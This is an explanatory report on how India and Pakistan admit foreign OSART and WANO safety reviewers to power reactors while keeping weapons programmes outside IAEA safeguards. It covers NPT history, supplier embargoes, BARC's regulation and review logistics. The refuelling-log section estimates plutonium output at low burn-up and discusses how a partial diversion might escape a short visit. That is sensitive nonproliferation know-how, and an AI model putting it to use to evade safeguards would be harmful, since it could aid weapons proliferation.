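# How India and Pakistan host reactor safety reviews while keeping their weapons programmes closed

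## Two nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, and the bodies that review reactor safety

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and civil nuclear power stations. Neither has joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to build such weapons. Both governments keep their weapons programmes closed to foreigners, but they invite foreign engineers into some of their power reactors to watch the staff at work and assess how safely the plant runs.

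India has a much larger fleet than Pakistan. The state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL) had 24 reactors operating in August 2026, with a capacity of 8.78 gigawatts, according to an official factsheet reported in IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). A 25th reactor, Rajasthan 8, reached its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 30 November 2026, and NPCIL expects it to enter commercial service by the end of March 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026).

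The number of Indian reactors "in operation" depends on which units are counted. NPCIL's unit-by-unit list in Aaj Tak's *भारत का न्यूक्लियर विस्तार प्लान* adds up to 24. It leaves out Rajasthan 1, which last ran in 2004, but includes Madras 1, which the IAEA's reactor database page *India* still showed as suspended in January 2026. A fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam belongs to a different state company, BHAVINI, which is still commissioning it and expects to complete it by March 2027.

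Pakistan had six power reactors at two sites in March 2026, with a combined capacity of 3,530 megawatts, according to Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan's application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) runs them. Its next unit, Chashma 5, should start up by 2030, so Pakistan very probably still has six at the end of 2026.

### What members of the treaty promise, and why both states stayed out

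Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire any, and must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses to verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons. In return, members keep the right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a share in the trade in equipment and knowledge, and all of them promise to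 negotiate towards disarmament.

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Either could join the treaty today only as a state without nuclear weapons, which would mean giving up its arsenal. India's government told the United Nations in 2014 that there was "no question" of joining on those terms (Singh, 2014, *India refuses to join NPT as non-nuclear state*). Its position has not changed. In a UN debate in October 2025, Ambassador Anupam Ray called India "a responsible nuclear-weapon State", a status it cannot hold under the treaty (Ray, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*).

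In 1968 India publicly objected to the treaty on principle. Its diplomats said that the treaty let existing arsenals keep growing, had no real link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work, and would send inspectors only to countries without bombs. Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, found more calculated reasoning in government files from that spring. On 11 April 1968, India's negotiator at the disarmament talks advised the delegation to repeat these objections at the UN but propose no amendments, because an amendment might commit India to signing. He also wanted it to mention China, which had tested a bomb in October 1964, without making China look like India's main reason for objecting, because that might lead the great powers to offer security guarantees and increase public demand at home for an Indian bomb.

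Kumar concludes that the government wanted to keep the option of building a nuclear weapon, and the internal notes are better evidence of motive than the speeches. He also argues that India had decided before the Americans and Soviets tabled their joint draft in March. That is harder to establish from these papers, because the negotiator's note dates from April and proves only that ministers had decided by then. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly adopted the draft by 95 votes to 4, and India was one of 21 states that abstained.

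Canada sold India a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in July 1960, and about six months later Pakistan asked Canada for a similar one. Mian (2000), in *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)*, dates the start of Pakistan's weapons programme to 1972. He adds that Pakistan refused to put its whole nuclear programme under safeguards, which would have covered its secret weapons facilities.

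A state outside the treaty can still accept safeguards on a particular plant or stock of material. The IAEA applies these item-specific safeguards in three countries, India, Pakistan and Israel. In March 2026, its board approved an agreement for a single reactor, Chashma 5. Such agreements exist largely because of trade. The NPT bars its members from selling nuclear material or specialised nuclear equipment to a state it doesn't recognise as a nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards, so imported reactors tend to be subject to inspection. The inspectors have no general right to look around the rest of the country. In India, a separation plan, described in the next section, divides the civil facilities under safeguards from those outside them.

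### How one reactor makes electricity and plutonium

Twenty of India's 24 operating reactors are pressurised heavy-water reactors. Pakistan's first power reactor, Karachi 1 (KANUPP in older literature), was the same type. PAEC shut it down permanently in 2021.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which does not split easily. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which does. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases heat and two or three fast neutrons, which are much more likely to split other nuclei if they are slowed down first. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but also absorbs many of them, so a reactor that uses it needs uranium enriched in uranium-235. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, absorbs very few, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. ETV Bharat's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Project Has Reached First Criticality*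 (2026) notes this difference between India's own reactors and light-water ones.

Karachi 1 held about 30 tons of natural uranium and 140 tons of heavy water. The fuel sat in bundles inside tubes called channels. Pressurized heavy water flowed through the channels and carried the heat to six steam generators, where it boiled ordinary water to make steam for a turbine. At full power, the reactor produced 433 megawatts of heat, which yielded 137 megawatts of electricity.

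In any uranium reactor, some neutrons strike uranium-238, and a nucleus that absorbs one turns within days into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb. A heavy-water plant is easier to exploit, mainly because a fuelling machine can push fresh bundles into a channel and take used ones out while the reactor runs. Leaving a bundle in for a long time is economical for generating electricity. But the longer it stays, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons of its own and can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early. An operator who wanted good weapons plutonium would therefore take bundles out early. At a light-water plant, that would mean shutting the reactor down and opening the vessel, which outsiders have some chance of noticing.

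A country with its own uranium and a fuel workshop can run a natural-uranium reactor without buying enriched fuel, so no foreign supplier knows how many fuel bundles went in. It still needs a reprocessing plant to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium.

Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, planned from the beginning to use plutonium, in three stages. In the first, heavy-water reactors leave plutonium in their used fuel. In the second, fast breeder reactors run on that plutonium and produce more usable fuel than they consume. The third draws on India's large thorium reserves. The breeder at Kalpakkam reached its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, which the government's press office, PIB, counts as India's entry into the second stage. Plutonium from an Indian heavy-water plant's used fuel can therefore go into another reactor or, in principle, a warhead, and nobody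 can tell which by observing the plant's control room.

### The suppliers leave

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor Canada had supplied. That December Canada announced a stricter safeguards policy and began renegotiating terms with its customers, including Pakistan. On 22 December 1976 it limited future shipments to states that had ratified the NPT or accepted safeguards on their entire nuclear programme, and said it would stop shipments to any non-nuclear state that exploded a device. These terms were stricter than the NPT, which requires a seller to secure safeguards only on the trade in question, and neither India nor Pakistan met them.

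India had more engineers than Pakistan and a second Canadian-designed power reactor, Rajasthan 2, still unfinished. The reactor went critical in October 1980. Since then India has built heavy-water plants to its own designs, at first of 220 megawatts and more recently of 700.

Pakistan depended on foreign suppliers for its Karachi 1 reactor. Canadian General Electric had built it as a turnkey project and imported nearly all the manufactured equipment. Hussain, a member of the plant's staff, writes in *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*, which covers the period to 1995, that Canada cut off technical help, including design and operating information, after India's nuclear test. The embargo of 1976 then stopped supplies of fuel, heavy water and spare parts. Karachi 1 stood idle for most of 1979.

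Mian blames India's weapons ambitions, not Pakistan's. He has a point about the timing. But he also reports that Canada offered Pakistan a way to keep its supplies, and that the talks failed because Pakistan would not open its whole programme.

PAEC finished its own fuel plant in 1977 and a first test bundle in 1978, and from September 1980 Karachi 1 ran on Pakistani fuel. Its engineers also learned to make parts, including a replacement tube bundle for a heat exchanger, and spent 15 person-years rewriting the software of the control computers. When jaws on the fuelling machine cracked in 1988, the regulator kept the plant shut until staff had made and tested new ones. Hussain calls the embargoes "a blessing in disguise", but he also counts 280 outages in 23 years, a high number compared with other Canadian-designed plants, which he attributes mainly to the loss of the supplier.

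How much isolation hurt Karachi 1's performance depends on the measure. By Hussain's figures, the plant was fit to run for 55.9 per cent of its life up to 1995 (its availability), but it made only 28.4 per cent of the electricity that full power throughout would have given (its load factor). Later figures are close to the load factor. Mian quotes 28.6 per cent up to 1997 for a related measure, energy availability, and Nuclear Engineering International (2012) gives a load factor of 28.5 per cent up to 2012. In 1994, its best year for availability, the plant was fit to run 86 per cent of the time but reached an energy availability of only 48 per cent, which suggests that it spent most of the year at not much more than half power.

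Hussain explains this partly by Karachi's small, unstable grid, which could not take the full output. Mian blames poor management, and points out that energy availability stayed below 48 per cent for the rest of the period, long after the home-made fuel arrived. Both can cite the Rajasthan reactors in support. Rajasthan 1, which was similar to Karachi 1 in age and design, did even worse, at 23.1 per cent up to 1997. Rajasthan 2 also lost its supplier and reached 46.2 per cent, though it was newer and had more engineers. The embargo explains Karachi 1's collapse in 1979, when energy availability fell to 2.7 per cent, better than it explains the next fifteen years.

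The isolation began to lift in 1989, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had persuaded operators everywhere that a disaster at one plant would hurt them all. Karachi 1 joined the CANDU Owners Group, a club of utilities with Canadian-designed reactors, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In May 1990 Canada agreed to help again, but only through the IAEA and only with safety work that the IAEA had recommended. Hussain considered new parts for the ageing fuelling machine essential, since the machine forms part of the barrier that holds in the reactor's coolant during refuelling. The Canadian government did not accept that this was a safety matter. Hussain gives no reason for its position, but the machine also removes plutonium-bearing fuel from the running reactor.

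### Safety, safeguards and security

Canada's condition works only if people can tell safety apart from security and safeguards, and the three terms are easy to confuse. All three were concerns at Karachi 1.

*Safety* means preventing accidents and limiting the harm they do. The operator is mainly responsible for it, and the national regulator checks the operator and can refuse its requests. In 1989, staff investigating trouble with refuelling found a fuel channel that had sagged by 49 millimetres. The regulator held the plant to about 60 per cent of capacity until 1993, when Canadian specialists working with IAEA assistance removed the channel and found that the fault was confined to it.

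*Safeguards* address a different risk, that the state itself might take nuclear material for weapons. IAEA inspectors carry out the checks under a legal agreement, which for Karachi 1 was a three-way agreement of 1969 between Canada, Pakistan and the agency. Once PAEC could make its own fuel, the IAEA could no longer reliably count the bundles passing through the reactor. In late 1981 its Director General told the board that the agency could no longer certify that nobody had diverted used fuel from Karachi 1. The IAEA asked for better-placed cameras and for electronic counters to register each bundle. Pakistan accepted some of these requests, and after further talks and measures the agency was able to certify the reactor's fuel again in early 1983.

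*Nuclear security* is protection against theft, sabotage and attack, whether by intruders or disloyal employees. If someone had broken into Karachi 1 to wreck the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling, or had walked out with a fuel bundle, that would have been a security failure even if no radiation escaped. The plant had a principal security officer to guard against such acts. The state's own authorities are responsible for checking his work, and foreigners see it only if the government requests an IAEA advisory mission, known as IPPAS, which a later section covers.

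The same bundle of fuel is a safety concern if it leaks, a security concern if a thief takes it, and a safeguards concern if the government diverts it to weapons.

### Regulators, and the reviewers who are not inspectors

India's regulator is the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB). In 2023 it answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, which makes nuclear policy and reports to the prime minister. IAEA's *Country Review Report for India* (2023) describes this as "effective separation" between the regulator and the producers of nuclear energy. The report comes out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members report on their civil reactors and question one another. A country group that included both India and Pakistan agreed the text by consensus, so the phrase is not an outside assessment. In Pakistan, a directorate for nuclear safety regulated reactors during the middle years of the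 Karachi 1 reactor, and the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA) does so now.

A regulator has authority over the plant. NPCIL could not start Rajasthan 8 in November 2026 until AERB cleared the reactor, and it needs further clearances as it raises the power in steps.

The IAEA sets international safety standards as well as applying safeguards. It sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) to a plant only when the government requests one. The team's experts, who come from several countries, compare the way the plant is run with the IAEA's standards. Karachi 1 hosted OSART teams in 1985 and 1989.

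WANO is an association of the companies and state bodies that operate nuclear plants. Governments are not members. Its peer reviews do a similar job, using people from other operators who do the same work at their own plants. In November 1994 it sent 20 experts to Karachi 1 for two weeks. Hussain reports that the plant was strengthening the weak areas they found.

He also writes that OSART "inspected" the plant and both times found that it met the agency's operating standards. That account comes from the operator's side, and the verdict concerned how people worked more than the condition of the metal. The sagging fuel channel came to light in the same year as the 1989 visit. "Inspected" is also the wrong word, because an inspector works under a law or an agreement and can demand access, stop the plant or report a breach. OSART members and WANO reviewers come by invitation and can recommend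 changes but not order them.

Review teams examine how a plant is run, such as how the operators train and how the maintenance crews look after ageing equipment. They do not look for weapons work, count fuel bundles or follow used fuel after it leaves the site. A team could praise a reactor whose plutonium went straight into a weapons programme and still have done the job its hosts asked it to do.

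## Drawing the line between what reviewers may see and what stays closed

A safety team can keep out of weapons work only if its hosts have decided beforehand which sites and records belong to that work. Neither India nor Pakistan has done this in a single document. The limits come from the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which both have joined, the powers of each national regulator, the plant operators' business, and the list of facilities under safeguards. These limits differ. For example, eight Indian reactors appear to have admitted foreign safety reviewers while staying closed to the IAEA's safeguards inspectors.

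### What the convention and the review missions cover

The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) applies to land-based civil nuclear power plants and to the stores and treatment facilities on the same site that directly serve them. It does not cover submarine reactors, research reactors, enrichment plants, separate reprocessing plants or weapons sites. The convention does not define "civil", so each government decides which plants to report on.

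India ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) on 31 March 2005, before it had divided its reactors into civil and strategic ones. The Government of India's *National Report, Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022) covers all land-based power plants and lists 22 units, with the type, owner, supplier and starting date of each. The list has no column for safeguards, and eight of the units were outside them. The Government of India's *National Report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2012), written after the Fukushima accident, states the same scope. Other members can therefore question India about safety at Kaiga or Madras, which safeguards inspectors have no right to enter. In practice, India treats any plant that makes electricity for the grid as civil under the CNS, but for safeguards it counts only the plants it has put on a list.

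An IRRS mission is an IAEA review of how a national regulator does its job, so it leaves out sites the regulator doesn't control without anyone having to forbid them. IAEA staff and the Pakistani regulator, PNRA, agreed the list of subjects for the 2014 mission to Pakistan at a meeting in Islamabad in March 2013. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to Pakistan* (2014) lists power plants, research reactors, waste facilities, radiation sources, decommissioning and subjects such as emergency planning, but not enrichment or reprocessing. The team described PNRA as having full control of "(civilian)" nuclear and radiation safety. It also noted that the ordinance of 2001 does not state the scope of its safety objective, which the team took to be all civilian facilities and activities. The restriction to civilian sites seems to rest more on practice than on the text of the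 law.

The team watched PNRA inspectors work at the research reactor of the Pakistan Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology, outside Islamabad. That reactor is under safeguards. Next to the institute is New Laboratories, where Pakistan separates plutonium outside any safeguards agreement.

Safety reviews examine the plant's operator. In India that is NPCIL, which designs, builds and runs power stations and has no weapons laboratory. The used fuel belongs to the government, which either leaves it at the station or takes it away for reprocessing by its own agencies. A WANO reviewer could therefore follow all of NPCIL's work without seeing what happens to the fuel after it leaves the station. In Pakistan, PAEC runs both the power stations and the reactors that make plutonium for weapons, though at separate sites.

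India has since written a similar division into law. The SHANTI Act, which received presidential assent on 20 December 2025, allows private Indian companies to apply for licences to build and run power reactors. The central government keeps control of fissile material accounting, spent fuel custody and reprocessing, enrichment, and heavy water production (Oak and Budhwar, *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, 2026). The detailed rules were still drafts in August 2026, when the Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) put them out for comment (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026).

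### Who regulates India's weapons laboratory

India's main weapons laboratory is the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Mumbai, where the CIRUS reactor stood and a larger one, Dhruva, still makes plutonium. The Department of Atomic Energy set up the civil regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), in November 1983 with authority over all the department's installations, and AERB reviewed the safety of BARC's main facilities from then until 2000.

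On 25 April 2000, the department's secretary, R. Chidambaram, removed BARC from AERB's oversight by an office memorandum, according to Belfer Center's *Undermining nuclear safety*. Other accounts give later dates, probably because the order went through several stages. Business Standard's *BARC to hand over nuclear project* mentions a presidential notification in May, and AERB's own history puts the transfer in June.

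That July a member of parliament asked whether the government meant to keep the weapons programme out of AERB's jurisdiction, and whether it had set up a separate panel to regulate it. The minister's written answer, in Lok Sabha's *Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2000), uses the word "weapons" only in the phrase "Nuclear Weapon States". She replied that BARC's director had set up internal safety committees to take over from AERB and ensure "safety in strategic activities", and that other nuclear-armed states did the same. She added that BARC would still follow AERB's codes and its radiation limits for the public. A week later she gave the same reply to a second member, who had asked only about BARC (Lok Sabha's *Bhabha Atomic Research Centre* (2000)). Writing more bluntly in the magazine *Frontline*, Ramachandran traced the order to the growth of weapons work after India's 1998 tests and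 to the department's wish to announce that work to the world.

The new body is the BARC Safety Council. According to BARC's published list of its duties, the council grants consents at every stage from choosing a site to decommissioning, issues safety directives, and regulates the points where safety and security meet. It also advises the director of BARC, the laboratory it regulates. It granted 83 consents in 2023, but outsiders cannot check its work, and the number of consents doesn't show whether BARC has corrected safety deficiencies. Frontline's *Undermining nuclear safety* recalled that AERB had listed serious deficiencies in a 1995 document, and argued that after the April order nobody outside BARC would ever learn whether the laboratory had corrected the ones there.

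The order also limited what an IRRS team could learn when it came to India fifteen years later, in 2015. The team reviewed AERB, which no longer had any role at BARC.

A facility's purpose determines whether reviewers may see it, regardless of who designed it. BARC designed a 300-megawatt power reactor to burn thorium, and Atomic Energy Commission chairman Anil Kakodkar said the reactor's safety review had to pass to AERB because a power reactor falls in the public domain. AERB had completed a first review of the design by 2022.

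### How India sorted its power reactors

In a joint statement on 18 July 2005, the United States agreed to help India back into nuclear trade, and India agreed to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its strategic ones and put the civil ones under safeguards (Kumar, 2026, *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?*). The resulting separation plan, which the Indian government presented to parliament in 2006, covered 22 power reactors, running or under construction, and promised safeguards on 14 of them by 2014.

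India had little choice about six of the 14 reactors on its civil list, because foreign suppliers had already insisted on safeguards. These were Tarapur 1 and 2 (American), Rajasthan 1 and 2 (Canadian) and Kudankulam 1 and 2 (Russian). India had built another 16 reactors itself and split them evenly. It put Rajasthan 3 to 6, Kakrapar 1 and 2 and Narora 1 and 2 on the civil list. It kept Kaiga 1 to 4, Madras 1 and 2 and Tarapur 3 and 4 off the list, along with the fast breeder at Kalpakkam.

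India put Rajasthan 3 to 6 on its civil list and left Kaiga 1 to 4 off, although all eight reactors are the same standard 220-megawatt model. The government excluded any facility it considered important to the strategic programme, including plants that did no strategic work themselves but stood inside a larger strategic site. It did not treat a grid connection as proof that a reactor was civil, because any power reactor needs one. The location rule fits Madras 1 and 2, which stand at Kalpakkam beside the breeder and a reprocessing plant, but it fits Kaiga poorly, since that site has only power reactors. The more likely reason is that India wanted to keep some used fuel free of foreign conditions, whether for its breeders or for weapons.

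Inspectors at the Tarapur site may enter units 1 and 2 but not units 3 and 4. India offered safeguards on the site's reprocessing plant only for periods when the plant handles fuel from safeguarded reactors.

The civil list became commercially important on 6 September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree common rules, exempted India from a rule dating from 1992. The rule limited most nuclear sales to states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The exemption covers only goods for safeguarded civil facilities, so reactors on the list can use imported uranium, while the others must use India's own. France signed a cooperation agreement with India on 30 September, ten days before the United States did, and Russia followed in December. The exemption also helped reactors off the list, because each tonne of uranium that India imports for Rajasthan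 leaves a tonne of domestic uranium for Kaiga or Dhruva.

A new safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009. India places a facility under the agreement by notifying the IAEA, and in December 2014 it added Narora, which completed the 14 reactors it had promised. India alone decides whether to add later reactors. Three 700-megawatt heavy-water reactors have started since then, Kakrapar 3 and 4 and Rajasthan 7, and none of them is on the 2006 list.

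An Additional Protocol to the agreement came into force in July 2014, but it did little to change what inspectors may see. In most countries, an Additional Protocol lets inspectors ask to visit places beyond the declared nuclear facilities. India's version mainly commits it to reporting its nuclear exports, and gives inspectors no access to plants that are not on the list.

### Pakistan's simpler division

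Pakistan did not need a separation plan because it has imported all its power reactors, each under a safeguards agreement limited to that reactor or pair of reactors. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced on 4 March 2026 that the IAEA's board had unanimously approved the latest agreement, for Chashma 5. Nuclear Engineering International reported that China National Nuclear Corporation is building this 1,200-megawatt light-water reactor for about $4.8 billion, mostly on Chinese credit. Builders poured the first concrete in December 2024, so approval came 15 months into construction and about four years before the reactor is planned to start operating.

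The Nuclear Suppliers Group has not given Pakistan a waiver. China, which joined the group in 2004, has defended its sales to Pakistan as the continuation of a deal it made before joining, and other members have disputed this. Item-specific safeguards meet the NPT's condition on such a sale but not the group's stricter rule.

The ministry called Pakistan's nuclear power operations "fully safeguarded" in its announcement. That is accurate, but it covers only the six power reactors. At Khushab, in Punjab, PAEC has four heavy-water reactors that make plutonium for weapons, the first operating since 1998. No outside supplier could demand safeguards on them, and no agreement covers them. They supply no electricity, so the CNS does not apply to them.

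Pakistan therefore has no equivalent of Kaiga, which supplies the grid but is not under safeguards. It came closest in the early 1980s, when Karachi 1 had begun to run on Pakistani fuel and the IAEA could not verify all of it.

### Which reactors foreign teams have reviewed

NPCIL invited its first WANO team in 1998. According to the Government of India, by August 2022 WANO had peer-reviewed all the country's operating plants at least once, most of them at least twice, and some three or four times.

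| Reactors | IAEA safeguards | WANO peer review | OSART mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2 | Yes | First round done by 2022 | – |
| Tarapur 3–4 | No | First round done by 2022 | – |
| Rajasthan 2 | Yes | Most recently 2019 | – |
| Rajasthan 3–4 | Yes, since 2010 | Most recently 2019 | 2012, with a follow-up |
| Rajasthan 5–6 | Yes, since 2009 | First round done by 2022 | – |
| Madras 1–2 | No | First round done by 2022 | – |
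| Narora 1–2 | Yes, since 2014 | First round done by 2022 | – |
| Kakrapar 1–2 | Yes, since 2010 | Most recently 2022 | – |
| Kaiga 1–4 | No | First round done by 2022 | – |
| Kudankulam 1–2 | Yes | First round done by 2022 | – |
| Kakrapar 3–4, Rajasthan 7 | Not on the 2006 list | – | – |
| Karachi 1 (shut 2021) | Yes | 1994 | 1985, 1989 |
| Chashma 1–4, Karachi 2–3 | Yes | – | – |

The review columns are based on India's 2022 report and, for Karachi 1, Hussain's history of the plant. "Most recently" means up to August 2022. A dash means that neither source names a review. It does not show that none took place, especially for Pakistan's Chinese-built reactors, which neither source covers.

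India's list of operating plants includes Madras, Kaiga and Tarapur 3 and 4. Those eight reactors have never been under IAEA safeguards, so they were outside safeguards whenever WANO visited. Some of the other plants may have been as well. Narora, for example, was outside safeguards until 2014, so IAEA inspectors could not count the fuel there at the time of any earlier visit.

The evidence is limited because it is the Indian government's own statement, and WANO shares its review reports only with its members. Among operating stations, India's report links dated WANO reviews only to those under safeguards, so the claim that the eight reactors outside safeguards were also reviewed rests on the word "all". There is still some reason to trust the claim. The same report describes a visit from Madras to a station near Moscow as the first exchange of its kind between nuclear plants anywhere, so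 Madras was hardly hidden from other operators. WANO's staff and reviewers, who come from many countries, would also know if their teams had never been to Kaiga.

If the statement is right, nobody had to prove peaceful use to get a safety review. An accident at Kaiga would hurt WANO's other members however the station's plutonium was used. The only IAEA OSART mission on India's list went to Rajasthan 3 and 4, which had come under safeguards two years earlier. India chose the station, and one mission isn't enough to establish a rule, but Rajasthan was the easier choice because the IAEA was already accounting for the fuel there.

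### What the refuelling log gives away

Fuel counts matter because they show how a heavy-water reactor is making its plutonium. The key quantity is burn-up, the heat that a tonne of uranium has produced by the time it leaves the reactor:

burn-up = heat produced ÷ uranium discharged

Burnup is measured in megawatt-days per tonne of uranium. An Indian 220-megawatt reactor produces about 750 megawatts of heat, or 750 megawatt-days in a day at full power. When run for electricity, it gets about 7,000 megawatt-days from each tonne, so it uses 750 ÷ 7,000 = 0.107 tonnes of uranium a day. That is eight fuel bundles of a little over 13 kilograms each. The fuelling machine usually changes eight bundles at a time, so it refuels about one channel a day.

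To produce weapons plutonium, the operator would remove the fuel at around 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, before much plutonium-240 had built up. The same reactor would then need seven times as much fuel. The yearly figures below assume that it runs at 80 per cent of full power, and the plutonium figures are approximate.

| | Run for electricity | Run for weapons plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-up (megawatt-days per tonne) | 7,000 | 1,000 |
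| Bundles changed per day at full power | 8 | 56 |
| Uranium used per year | 31 tonnes | 219 tonnes |
| Plutonium made per year | 115 kg | 200 kg |
| Share of plutonium-240 | about a quarter | about 5 per cent |

The IAEA reckons 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so 200 kilograms would be enough for about 25.

An outsider can get only one of the two figures needed to estimate how long fuel stayed in an Indian reactor. India reports each unit's electricity generation and outages to the IAEA's reactor database, and every quarter it shares WANO's performance indicators with operators worldwide. These data give the approximate heat produced, but not the tonnes of fuel used. WANO's fuel indicator measures radioactivity in the coolant, which reveals leaking fuel bundles but not how long intact ones stayed in the reactor.

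Reviewers inside the plant can easily find the missing refuelling rate, because they examine fuel handling and core management, and the staff who do that work record every channel they visit. A fuelling machine that served seven channels a day would be hard to miss, since it would wear out faster and the pool for used fuel would fill up at seven times the normal rate.

A more modest diversion would be harder to spot. If the operator pulled fuel early only from channels producing a tenth of the reactor's heat, the plant would use about 50 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 31, change about 13 bundles a day instead of eight, and make some 20 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. A reviewer on a two-week visit might attribute the extra work to a backlog after an outage or to leaking fuel. A new reactor also discharges part of its first load early for ordinary reasons. A WANO reviewer who did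 notice would have nowhere to record it, since his report concerns safety and goes to the operator.

Safeguards inspectors already have nearly everything in the fuelling logs at Rajasthan 3 and 4, but no foreigner has a right to see that information at Kaiga. India invited WANO to Kaiga anyway, which is weak evidence that the station runs mostly at ordinary burn-up, because an operator that had to explain using 56 bundles a day would have good reason to keep visitors out. The invitation gives no evidence about how a few channels are run or what happens in the months between visits. It also doesn't reduce the larger uncertainty about what the government does with ordinary used fuel after it leaves the station. A quarter of the plutonium in that fuel is plutonium-240, which makes it good breeder fuel and poor, but not useless, bomb material.

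### Whether India ever separated civil from military work

Indian critics have long argued that no line separated the power programme from the weapons programme. *India's Nuclear Prowess*, an India Together article written in the late 1990s, denied that any "well-defined boundary line" existed between them and held that the same secrecy covered both. Its best evidence concerns two accidents at civil plants that had nothing to do with weapons. AERB and NPCIL each set up an inquiry after a turbine fire at Narora cut off all power to the unit in 1993, and again after part of the containment dome at Kaiga collapsed during construction in 1994, but none of the reports were made public. The article also quotes A. Gopalakrishnan, a former chairman of AERB, who in 1996 called nuclear regulation in India "a total farce", and notes that AERB's chairman reported to the head of the department he was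 supposed to regulate.

The government has responded to its critics mostly by separating strategic from civil work. In 2000 it gave strategic work at BARC its own safety regulator, and in 2006 it published a list of civil reactors. Some of the critics' charges are also now out of date. According to the article, India's public auditor did not examine the DAE, but by 2022 the auditor had examined both AERB and NPCIL, and its findings are public. India also publishes its CNS reports on AERB's website. Oak and Budhwar expect the 2025 Act, which gives AERB a statutory basis for the first time, to make it more independent of the DAE.

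These changes separate the civil and weapons programmes' buildings and legal powers more clearly than their people. In 2022 AERB still answered to the Atomic Energy Commission and got its technical support mainly from BARC, so the weapons laboratory that left AERB's supervision in 2000 still advised it on the safety of civil reactors. Many of NPCIL's engineers spend their first year at BARC's training school. The critics were right that the same small establishment staffs, advises and oversees both power stations and weapons laboratories, and a list of reactors does not change this. They overstated the case if they meant that nobody could tell the two kinds of site apart.

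None of these reviews covers Dhruva, India's enrichment plant near Mysuru, New Laboratories or the Khushab reactors, and no foreign safety team has publicly reported visiting any of them. People who live near these sites depend on the assurances of the governments that run them.

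## Hosting a review, from the invitation to the exit meeting

Foreign engineers enter an Indian or Pakistani power station only by invitation. The host spends up to two years deciding which organisation to ask, which plant to show, which subjects to open to review, what to send ahead and who will work alongside the visitors. Both countries have used the IAEA's OSART missions and WANO's peer reviews, but in different proportions. India has hosted one OSART mission and says WANO has visited all its operating stations. Pakistan has hosted four OSART missions, two at Karachi 1 and two at Chashma 1, as well as several WANO teams.

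### OSART or WANO

An operator that wants an OSART mission applies through its national regulator or another government body. The letter goes to the IAEA's head of nuclear safety and security 18 to 24 months before the proposed visit. Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), it names the plant, the dates, a contact and, if the host has already decided it, the scope. It need not mention safeguards. Any IAEA member with a power plant in operation or commissioning can apply, so India and Pakistan, both members, can apply despite being outside the NPT.

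WANO works without governments, and an operator that joins must host reviews and help review other operators. The table compares the two services, drawing partly on the New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline for managers of new plants.

| | OSART mission | WANO peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The operator, through its government or regulator | The operator, as a duty of membership |
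| Yardstick | IAEA safety standards | WANO's own performance objectives and criteria |
| Leader | An IAEA official | A WANO team leader |
| Who can read the result | The host, its regulator and the IAEA, then the public unless the state objects | WANO members, and the regulator if the operator shares it |

A government that wants to show other countries an outside judgement has good reason to prefer OSART, because the regulator hears the findings and the report can become public. The drawbacks are the long lead time, the risk of embarrassing findings and the cost. According to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*, the operator, the plant or the regulator must formally agree to finance the review, although eligible countries can draw on an IAEA fund.

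A WANO review suits an operator that wants blunt advice from peers, since managers have less to fear from candour when only other members can read the results. But this secrecy means the review does little to reassure neighbours or critics, who have to take the operator's word for what it found.

The IAEA has also offered narrower visits. In 1989 one of its ASSET teams, which draw lessons from a single significant event, came to Karachi 1 after the fuelling machine had trouble locking. Abdul Ghafoor, a member of the plant's staff, writes in *IAEA ASSET service* (1996) that the visit led to many safety improvements. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Pakistan* (2022), Pakistan's regulator had an IRRS review in 2014 and hosted a follow-up from 28 February to 7 March 2022 that covered the same kinds of civil facility.

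### Choosing the plant

A government requests an OSART review for one plant, so it decides which part of its fleet the IAEA will see. It is likely to get a flattering report if it picks a strong plant. Staff at a weak plant have more to learn from the visit, but the government would also have more problems to explain afterwards.

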